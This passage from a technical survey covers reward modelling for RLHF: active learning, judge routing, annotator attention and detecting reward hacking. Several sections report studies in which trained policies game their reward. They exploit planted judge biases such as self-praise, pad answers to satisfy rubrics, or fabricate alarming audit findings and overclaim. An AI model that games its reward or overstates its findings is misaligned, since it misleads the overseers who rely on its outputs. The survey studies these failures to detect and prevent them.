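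Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors even in ensembles with different pretraining. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the policy's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Training with the ensemble produced the same patterns as training with its individual members.

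Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty reasonably well for close decisions, but optimization moves the policy far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction and the ensemble underestimates uncertainty. They suspect that epistemic neural networks have the same weakness.

More diverse members can lower the correlation. Different pretraining seeds did so in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, although the members still had the same architecture and learned from text in the same collection. Judges from different developers differ in more ways, but they can still share a preference. Liu and colleagues trained separately with each of four judges from three developers, and the average response grew from 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a length penalty brought the average back to 1,815 characters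 without lowering the score, so most of the extra text was apparently unnecessary. If two judges favor long answers, they will not disagree about them, and the dropping rule will keep those answers.

Making an ensemble more diverse cannot correct a mistake in the labels that all its members learn from. If annotators tend to prefer confident answers to correct ones, every reward model that accurately predicts their choices will score confident answers higher too. Training each member on labels from a different group of people could expose mistakes that only one group makes, but it would split an already small set of labels, leaving each member with fewer examples.

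Another option is to penalize unfamiliar responses instead of those on which an ensemble disagrees. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on responses from the starting policy. When the second network predicts badly on a new response, that response is probably unlike its training data, so the method lowers the response's score. This can catch a strange response that every member of an ensemble would overrate. In best-of-N tests on mathematics problems, predicting the reward model's features worked much better than predicting those of a random network.

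However, a penalty on unfamiliar responses discourages real improvements along with errors, because a policy cannot improve much without writing things that its starting model rarely would. The penalty also misses errors in familiar-looking responses, such as a false statement in an ordinary style. The team needs human judgments of the new responses themselves to distinguish an improvement from a shared error.

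## Choosing which cases to send to people

A team that asks people to judge a policy's new responses has to decide which responses to show them. It can pick at random, which is simplest, or use active learning, which picks the comparisons that should improve the reward model most. Active learning has saved many labels in some experiments and none in others.

### Ensemble disagreement as a query trigger

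A common form of active learning asks people about the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. Each round has five steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. Every member of the ensemble scores the responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns each pair of scores into a predicted probability that a person would prefer the first response.
3. For each pair, the team computes the variance of this probability across the members.
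4. People compare the pairs with the highest variance.
5. The reward models train on the new labels, and the policy trains on the updated reward.

The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so each member's arbitrary constant cancels out. The table shows how the rule treats three pairs.

| Predicted probability that a person prefers the first response | Variance | Sent to people? |
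|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from every member | 0 | No |
| 0.1 from half the members, 0.9 from the other half | 0.16 | Yes |
| 0.95 from every member, when the true figure is 0.2 | 0 | Never |

For the second pair, the average is 0.5 and every prediction is 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16. A label on this pair is much more useful than one on the first. If a person chooses the first response, the members that predicted 0.9 become nine times as credible as those that predicted 0.1. Weighting them accordingly raises the average to 0.82 and lowers the variance to 0.06. A label on the first pair would not favor any member over another, because they all predicted the same probability.

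The members share an error on the third pair, and people would contradict all of them four times out of five. The rule never selects this pair unless labels on other pairs happen to change the members' predictions, so some queries have to be random. If 1% of all pairs have an error like this and the team picks 2,000 of its 20,000 comparisons at random, it can expect about 20 such pairs, and people will contradict a confident prediction in about 16. Residual correction also needs random labels, and the team can keep some of them out of training as an audit set.

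### From Atari games to language models

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used this disagreement trigger to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. People compared two clips of an agent's recent behavior, each one or two seconds long. To test the trigger, the researchers ran the same training with randomly chosen clips, using 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. For this test, a program generated the labels from each task's true reward. In some tasks, choosing clips by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. They called the trigger a "crude approximation" and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would help the agent.

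"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested what happens when people give all their labels at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The paper concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training, which is a separate matter from which clips they see.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, say the 2017 selection rule helped in about three quarters of the tasks. They tested it on an existing set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one with the highest variance, until they had 4,096 labels. The reward models had 417 million parameters. Over five training runs, neither this rule nor two other active selection rules did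 significantly better than random selection.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the people with a reward model trained on all the human labels, so that they knew the correct probability for every pair, and compared the ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement predicted the ensemble's errors poorly. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same language model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its pretrained state, which also keeps the members similar to each other.

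An excellent choice of 4,096 labels also might not have done much better than a random one, because a reward model of the same size trained on all 93,000 or so comparisons agreed with people only 62% of the time.

Asghari and colleagues got a very different result in March 2026. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, one comparison per prompt, using four versions of RLHF.

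| Version | Source of the responses | Pair compared |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Random |
| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons | Random |
| Online | A policy updated after every batch | Random pair from 16 responses |
| Information-directed | A policy updated after every batch | Highest-variance pair from 16 responses |

The information-directed version measured variance with an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of one shared language model. The ensemble added less than 5% to the model's parameters. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this version produced a policy that performed as well as one trained offline with 200,000.

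This tenfold saving combines gains from online training and from choosing queries, and Asghari and colleagues report that both are large. Comparing the last two versions isolates the effect of choosing queries fairly well. Those versions also differ in the layers that produce the score, but Asghari and colleagues found that the more complex layers did not help the other versions.

The comparison between offline and online training is less well controlled because the two versions differed in more than the timing of the labels. The online version trained its policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while the offline version used random pairs. The online version also added a small positive constant to every training signal, and its performance collapsed partway through training without it.

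Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with offline training, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/n₀)^(−b)

where n is the number of comparisons and n₀ and b are fitted constants. With b = 0.1, halving the rate of losses takes 1,024 times as many comparisons. With b = 0.2, it takes 32 times as many. A small error in b can therefore change the projection enormously, and a billion comparisons is 5,000 times as many as the offline experiment used.

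A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, simulated all the human choices in these comparisons. Its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, without the errors people make when tired or careless. The simulator also scored the final policies, so a policy that exploited its mistakes would have appeared to improve. Labels were not especially scarce. There were 64 simulated choices for every 2,048 responses the reward model scored, or about 3%, which is 16 times the label fraction in the invented example. The tenfold saving is impressive, but it still needs testing with real annotators.

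### Why the results conflict

One possible explanation is that active selection avoids asking people to compare nearly identical responses, of which there are many when a policy writes 16 responses to the same prompt. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Skipping pairs like the first saves labels even if variance is only a rough guide to the reward model's errors. Gleave and Irving could choose only from existing pairs, and they warn that this may have hidden some of the benefit.

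The quality of the uncertainty estimates may matter too. Asghari and colleagues used an epistemic neural network, which is designed to keep its members different. Gleave and Irving used an ordinary ensemble, whose estimates were still improving at 42 members. They suggest thousands might be enough.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in win rate from active selection over random selection, even when the policy kept generating new responses. The researchers trained models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using reward models and language models as judges. Active selection made each round of labeling and training take about 20 times as long. They argue that a pretrained model's own responses are already varied enough for random pairs to be informative. The clearest benefit of active selection was stability. When they trained a small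 Gemma model to be harmless, random selection sometimes severely degraded it, and its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points with one of the judges. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed.

However, their rule chose prompts for which the policy assigned low probabilities to its own responses, then chose the pairs with the largest difference in DPO scores. It did not use an ensemble, and neither quantity measures epistemic uncertainty. The experiment is therefore evidence against this rule, but much weaker evidence against using ensemble disagreement.

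The most uncertain pair may also be the wrong one to ask about. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 open models and compared several rules for selecting pairs, with a large language model as the annotator. Rules that selected pairs for a large difference in quality did better than one that selected the most uncertain pairs. They matched or beat standard ways of building preference data with as little as a sixth of the labels.

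Suppose the ensemble puts response A's score between 1.5 and 2.5, B's between −1.5 and −0.5, and C's between −1 and 2. Pairs that include C are the most uncertain, but A and B have the largest possible difference in score. DPO trains the policy directly on the labeled pairs, so the policy may learn more from a clear contrast. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same selection rules also produced better reward models.

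These experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right. A team that already sends some queries to people at random can run its own test. It can train one reward model on labels for randomly chosen queries and another on the same number of labels for actively chosen queries, then compare both models on held-out human labels.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

An uncertain pair can go to a stronger model before it goes to a person. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 human comparisons. The model takes two responses together and predicts which one a person would prefer. It also measures its uncertainty by estimating how far the pair is from its training data, using a formula similar to the Laplace approximation. If the uncertainty is above a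 threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, compares the responses, and its choice replaces the reward model's prediction.

The table shows reward models' accuracy, in percent, on two benchmarks when the same number of pairs is sent to the judge, chosen either by uncertainty or at random.

| Share sent to the judge | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RewardBench, at random | RM-Bench, by uncertainty | RM-Bench, at random |
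|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| About 10% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| About 25% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| About 43% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty clearly worked better here than choosing them at random. Routing may be an easier task than active learning, because the judge's verdict only has to be right about the pair being judged, whereas a training label has to improve the reward model's predictions on other pairs.

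Sending only uncertain pairs to a judge still misses the reward model's confident errors. RM-Bench's hard comparisons test whether style biases a reward model's judgments. On these, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Sending the most uncertain 44% of all pairs to the judge raised this to 65.3%, but the judge alone scored 78.9%. Many of the remaining errors were therefore on pairs that weren't uncertain enough to be sent to the judge.

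Xu and colleagues also trained policies with the combined reward. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided about as many random pairs. When the judge decided only 6% of pairs, chosen at random, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than without the judge. There is no obvious reason why a few better verdicts would hurt, so results may vary between training runs by more than the 1.3 points by which uncertainty-based routing beat random routing.

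Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people instead. The run that reached 29.8% called the judge 21,363 times. At $2 to $5 per comparison, human answers would have cost between $43,000 and $107,000, and training would have had to wait for them. It seems more practical to let a judge answer during training and have people label a small sample afterward, including some pairs the reward model was confident about.

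### Uncertainty that matters to the best policy

A reward model may be very uncertain about which of two terrible responses is worse. A label would settle this, but it would not improve a policy that already avoids both.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that comparing the wrong pairs can waste a huge number of labels. They study optimistic methods, which favor responses that might turn out to be good. Suppose the only possible answers are A, with a reward of 1, and B and C, with rewards of 0. One existing method favors answers according to how much better than A they could be. If no early comparison includes A, the labels don't rule out that B and C are much better, so the policy concentrates on them. People then compare B with C, which provides no information about A, so the same thing happens in the next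 round.

This policy has at least a 16% chance of staying far from the best one for exp(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the largest reward possible under the method's assumptions and β is the coefficient of the divergence penalty. That is about 11,000 rounds if R/β is 10, and more than 10^21 if R/β is 50.

Comparing every new answer with one from the starting policy can fail when that policy is poor. Suppose the policy's usual answer has a reward of 0, and two new answers have rewards of 10 and 8. Both new answers beat the usual one more than 99.9% of the time, so people's choices hardly show which is better. If people compared the two new answers directly, they would choose the better one 88% of the time.

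Li and Yan therefore compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, so the standard of comparison rises as the policy improves. They prove that the total loss relative to the best policy grows more slowly than the number of rounds and depends only polynomially on quantities such as R. Their proof covers a fixed list of answers without prompts, and the bound grows at least with the square of the number of answers, so the result is more useful for deciding which pairs to compare than for calculating how many labels a language model needs.

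Zhang, Chaudhari and Castro da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study an agent that learns from a fixed record of past behavior without rewards. The developer can buy reward labels for a few of the recorded states. A reward model trained on these labels then supplies a pessimistic reward for the rest. Assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they prove that with high probability the trained policy's loss relative to the best policy is at most

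(a term fixed by the record) + (2α/(1 − γ)) × √(average of σ² where the best policy goes)

Here σ is the reward model's uncertainty about a state and action, α sets the size of the penalty, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Labels can shrink only the second term, and only by reducing uncertainty about the states and actions the best policy visits. This matches Zhu and colleagues' coverage condition for pessimism, but applies it to choosing what to label.

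Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the method, called SURE, relies on the current one. It labels the recorded case with the highest value of

ρ × σ²/(1 + σ²)

where ρ is larger for cases from which the current policy tends to reach states it values highly. A case with ρ = 0.02 and σ² = 0.25 gets a value of 0.004. Another with ρ = 0.001 and σ² = 1 gets 0.0005, so SURE labels the first although the second is more uncertain. Because the current policy may be wrong about which states are valuable, ρ also gives some weight to everything in the record.

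The next table shows the percentage of states that each rule had to label to reach 95% of the performance possible with every reward, averaged over 50 trials.

| Simulated task | SURE | ρ only | Uncertainty only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20 | 1.46 | 1.96 | 2.25 |
| Large maze | 0.15 | 2.51 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Running robot | 0.71 | 4.10 | 2.49 | 7.06 |

In the mazes, selecting cases by uncertainty alone was barely better than selecting them at random, much as in some of the language experiments. Those experiments may also have used labels to reduce uncertainty that did not matter to a good policy. However, the maze simulator gave exact rewards, and human comparisons are much noisier.

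The tasks rank differently by number of labels than by share of states labeled. The large maze needed the smallest share, 0.15%, but it had roughly 4 million recorded states, so that share came to about 6,000 labels. A fourth task, with two rooms, needed labels for 3.17% of about 15,000 states, or fewer than 500 labels.

### Penalizing and querying the same responses

Zhang and colleagues use the same estimate of σ to lower the reward of uncertain responses and to select those responses for human labeling. These uses are compatible because the penalty affects what the policy learns to write now, while the new labels affect the reward model's later estimates.

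Suppose a familiar response has an estimated reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new kind of response has an estimate of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting a penalty of one standard deviation gives pessimistic rewards of 1.9 and 1.5, so training favors the familiar response. People then compare several responses of the new kind with familiar ones, which reduces the new kind's standard deviation to 0.3. If its estimate is now 2.6, its pessimistic reward rises to 2.3 and the policy can adopt it. If its estimate is now 1.2, its pessimistic reward falls to 0.9, and the penalty has kept the policy from adopting a worse kind of response.

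The policy might never learn that the new kind of response is better if it is trained with the penalty alone. Queries could show this, but without the penalty the policy could exploit an overestimated reward until enough labels arrived to correct it.

Unlike a fixed record, a language model trained with a penalty produces fewer uncertain responses to label. The team may therefore need to sample more widely when it collects comparisons than when it serves users. Asghari and colleagues did something similar, though without a penalty. Their policy chose each word piece at random from its five most probable options for labeling, and always chose the most probable one for evaluation.

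### How carefully to make each label

Active learning usually treats labels as equally informative once the pair is fixed, but a person who spends ten seconds on two legal arguments may miss an error that ten minutes would reveal. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by changing the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × gap

The gap is how much better response A would seem than the other response after full consideration. Attention is how strongly the gap affects the person's choice. The default covers other influences on the choice, such as the order or format of the responses.

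A comparison can therefore be hard because the responses are close in quality, or because one is much better but the difference is hard to notice. A gap of 0.2 with attention of 1 is an example of the first, and a gap of 2 with attention of 0.1 is an example of the second. With no default, the log-odds are 0.2 in both cases, and people choose A 55% of the time. Xing proves that attention and the gap cannot be separated using choices alone, because only their product affects the probabilities.

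This also changes how to interpret the first pair in the query example, for which every ensemble member predicted 0.5. The responses may be equally good, or the annotators may have missed a serious flaw. The ensemble's variance is zero either way, so the trigger will not send the pair to anyone who might find the flaw.

The number of labels needed to find out which response is better is proportional to

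1/(attention² × gap²)

When attention × gap is small, a labeler chooses the better response with probability of about 0.5 + (attention × gap)/4. The standard error of an observed proportion near 50% from n labels is 1/(2√n). Setting the excess over 0.5 equal to one standard error gives n = 4/(attention² × gap²). With a gap of 1, this is 16 labels at an attention of 0.5 and 64 at 0.25, so halving attention quadruples the number of labels needed. Xing also proves a lower bound for methods that choose each query based on earlier answers, so careful selection cannot make up for attention that stays low on every comparison.

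Careful labels can therefore take less time overall. If doubling the time spent on each comparison doubles attention, the team needs a quarter as many labels and half the total time. If it raises attention by only about 41%, the team needs half as many labels, because 1.41² is about 2, and the total time stays the same. Below that, quick labels take less total time, at least when there is no default.

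When people favor one kind of answer by default, collecting more quick labels may never lead to the right answer. Suppose a plain, correct answer is better than a long, flawed one by 1 in log-odds, but the default favors the long answer by 0.5. Attention multiplies the difference in quality but not the default. At an attention of 0.25, the log-odds of choosing the correct answer are 0.25 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.25, so people choose it only 44% of the time. At an attention of 1, they choose it 62% of the time.

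Gleave and Irving describe a likely real case. An earlier OpenAI project collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, and the resulting model learned to copy the opening sentences of the articles. The researchers suspected that annotators under time pressure had preferred copied text because its accuracy was easy to judge.

Unequal attention can distort a reward model even when most people choose correctly on every pair. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best of three responses and C is the worst. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easier to see. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, and adding more labels in the same proportions would not change this.

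There is suggestive evidence that this happens in practice. Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and found that no single set of scores could explain them all. The misfit was small, and it could also come from combining different prompts and voters.

In a separate experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same gap affected the most sensitive person's choices six times as strongly as the least sensitive person's. By the formula, the least sensitive person would need to give about 36 times as many labels.

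The bars experiment also recorded response times, which averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. Response time provided a little information about the size of the gap, more than a single choice did, which provided almost none. Xing therefore recommends that annotation platforms record response times. But a person who overlooks a hidden flaw may also answer quickly, and the bars had no hidden flaws, so it is unclear how well response times would identify cases that do.

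A more direct check is to give a random sample of the pairs that split the annotators evenly to experts with more time and access to sources. If the experts also split evenly, the responses are probably close in quality. If the experts mostly agree, the original annotators probably missed something, and the team should relabel similar pairs with the same care.

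## Recognizing the failures that model-made reward produces

Experts with enough time can find flaws that quick labels missed, but they cannot read everything a policy writes, so they need to know what to look for. One hypothesis is that as humans provide less of the training signal, a policy suffers less from random noise and more from consistent errors in the reward that it has learned to exploit. Careless labels err in all directions, so their errors tend to cancel out as the number of labels grows. But a scoring model that overrates long answers does so every time, and training makes those answers more common.

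### How training acts on bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three terms:

score = G + B + ε

G is the gold reward and ε is random noise. B is bias, the part of the error that depends on features of the response, such as its length.

An idealized training run multiplies each response's probability by exp(t × score), where t grows as training continues, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The average of any trait among the policy's responses then changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a relation of this kind, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, to models trained with GRPO. In its simplest example, the reward depends only on the quality of an action, but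 a trait that tends to accompany quality also spreads. A trait that no response has cannot spread, even if it would score well.

Leaving out noise for the moment, the two averages change as follows:

change in G = Var(G) + Cov(G, B)

change in B = Var(B) + Cov(G, B)

The table gives invented numbers for two stages of one run.

| Stage | Standard deviation of G | Standard deviation of B | Correlation | Change in G | Change in B |
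|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +1.20 | +0.45 |
| Late | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.06 | +0.85 |

The score rises in both stages, but in the second stage the whole increase comes from bias. The gold reward falls only if Cov(G, B) is below −Var(G), which requires bias to vary more than quality among the policy's responses. Training tends to create this condition because it removes the plainly bad responses first, and the remaining ones differ less in quality.

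The effect of noise in the reward depends on whether it changes each time a response is scored. If a judge would score the same response differently on a second reading, its errors favor no particular response, so they cancel out over many updates and mainly slow learning. When the noise has the same variance as the real differences in a GRPO group, dividing by the standard deviation shrinks those differences to about 71% of what they would be without noise. This is probably why randomly flipped rewards did so little harm in the MemReward experiment.

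A reward model, however, gives the same response the same score every time. Any errors it learned from careless labels are fixed, and a policy can exploit them like any other bias. More human labels would reduce these errors, but scoring more responses with the same model would not. The hypothesis is therefore right about noise that varies each time a judge scores a response, but wrong about noise in the labels that trained the reward model. The effect of that label noise depends on the number of human labels, not on their share of the training signal.

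### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training nobody knows G, and a judge has many biases at once. Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by adding a bias themselves. One judge scored each response against its rubric to give a "clean" score. A second judge added 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. In eight runs, they trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on either instruction following or medical questions.

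In six of the runs the policy learned to collect the bonus, and its clean score fell or leveled off while its total score kept rising. The exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. The covariance formula suggests why the timing varied so much. If a share q of the responses has the feature, q changes at the rate

0.5 × q(1 − q) + Cov(feature, G)

When one response in 1,000 has the feature, the first term is 0.0005. When half of them do, it is 0.125, or 250 times as large. A bias can therefore have almost no effect for hundreds of steps and then spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the format bonus, where the policy produced the required format only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Wang and colleagues suspect that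 the two runs without exploitation involved features too rare in those tasks for the policy to find.

The second term in the formula favors features that accompany good answers. On instruction following, the rewarded words were slightly more common in successful responses early in training (an odds ratio of 1.09), and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful responses (an odds ratio of 0.53), and its exploitation began at step 478. The other runs roughly fit this pattern, although six runs is a small sample.

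The exploitation also made the policy worse at its task. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8, the policy trained on the clean score 47.4, and the one trained with the self-praise bonus 36.1. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares whole answers, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following runs scored higher than the cleanly trained one (10.5 versus 8.5), perhaps because the judging model also gives self-praise higher scores.

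This is strong evidence that training finds a consistent bias when the policy already shows the rewarded feature occasionally. It is weaker evidence of how large judges' natural biases are. The half-point bonus was large, since Wang and colleagues counted a clean score above 0.5 as success. The clean score also came from a model, and that model's own biases counted as quality.

### Judges that misapply a rubric

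In rubric training, the error can lie in the judge or in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with automatically generated rubrics. The training judge was either the cheaper GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The gold standard was a panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

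Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
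| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

Some new credits would be wrong even without exploitation, because a noisy judge changes its verdicts from one check to the next, so a rise in wrong credits is better evidence of exploitation than their level. Scores on HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians, showed the same difference between the judges. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training.

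The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36%, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement, as when a criterion asks for a drug and its dose and the response names only the drug. In 35%, it credited something the response had only implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training.

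This is fairly direct evidence that a weaker judge fails more often but not in new ways. The groups are broad, though, and GPT-5.4, one of the panel members, wrote the descriptions behind them, so subtler differences could have gone unnoticed.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to detect the turning point without a panel. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then compare the average log-probability the policy gives each word piece in those responses with and without the rubric. If the averages are −0.5 with it and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy already writes as if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. The method only shows whether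 the policy is still learning to follow the rubric, so it would miss anything the rubric leaves out.

*Rubric Dropout* adds a second set of training curves and a partial remedy. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The training judge was again GPT-4o mini, and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per word. Both judges graded the policy on held-out questions every 20 steps. On difficult medical questions, the largest policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

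A judge that is equally lenient toward every response would raise its own curve without making the other judge's curve fall. The gold judge's own errors might change as the policy changes, a limitation acknowledged in the study. However, the training judge's errors were nearly all in one direction, and the policy's late responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. By the end, every science response hit the length limit, so a team could have noticed this failure by counting words.

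The remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All responses to the same prompt are graded on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The table shows the largest policy's average gold score over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

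The peaks barely changed, so dropout mostly reduced the later decline. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none.

Dropout leaves the bias in place, because every criterion keeps its relative weight on average. It adds noise, mostly to the rewards of responses whose advantage rests on a single criterion. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of staying, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns reward less reliably than a broadly better answer.

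Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If three criteria cover the same requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together gave higher gold scores at every model size. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the science results for the largest policy are hard to attribute to chance.

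### Rubrics that omit what matters

Even a perfect judge would not make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. To check for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had their three panel models compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against its starting model. The panel chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it was shown the rubric, but chose the starting model on 78.4% when it was not. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

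The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only about 9% rewarded making true claims or leaving out something unwanted. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also became longer and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether reweighting the rubrics would prevent the decline.

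The judges without a rubric were also models, but model judges usually favor longer answers, so their preference for the starting model's shorter answers is more convincing than the opposite result would have been.

The stronger training judge made far fewer mistakes, but the loss of overall quality shrank much less in medicine, from 2.26 points to 0.95. In science, it shrank from 1.65 to 0.31. A team with a weak judge has to worry about both the judge's mistakes and omissions in the rubric, but with a strong judge, the omissions probably account for most of the remaining error. The main type of failure can therefore change even when the share of human labels stays the same.

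Some rubrics even reward false answers. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that cannot be answered from the supplied evidence. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the documents describe no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", which confuses missing evidence with evidence of no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

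Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. Depending on the model, 8% to 26% of the rubrics scored a dishonest answer at least as high as the honest one. These rates depend heavily on which model checks for dishonesty. With the same 45 rubrics and answers, changing the checking model and its settings raised the rate from 33% to either 67% or 76%. Qin and colleagues did not train a policy. Their attacking model could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to find the weakness by trial and error.

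A model can also attack and repair rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a bad response that meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The model then checks that the defect is real and revises the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. The same language model attacks, repairs and reviews, so a mistake it doesn't recognize will probably survive every round.

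*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) shows the same kind of omission outside rubric training. Rosu and Wang trained a policy to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. When the reward depended on how concerning a single investigation looked, the policy learned to manufacture alarming findings. A second reward, for targets with a planted behavior, led it to state conclusions that it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target was more robust. The researchers also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the policy raised too many false alarms. These targets penalize overclaiming, as the criteria missing from the medical rubrics would have.

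### Policies that grade themselves

When a policy supplies its own reward, the errors in its answers also appear in the reward. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. If training rewards whichever answer is most common among 16 attempts, the wrong answer wins 72% of the time, the right one wins 14%, and the rest are ties. Training therefore tends to make the wrong answer more common, and so more likely to win the next vote.

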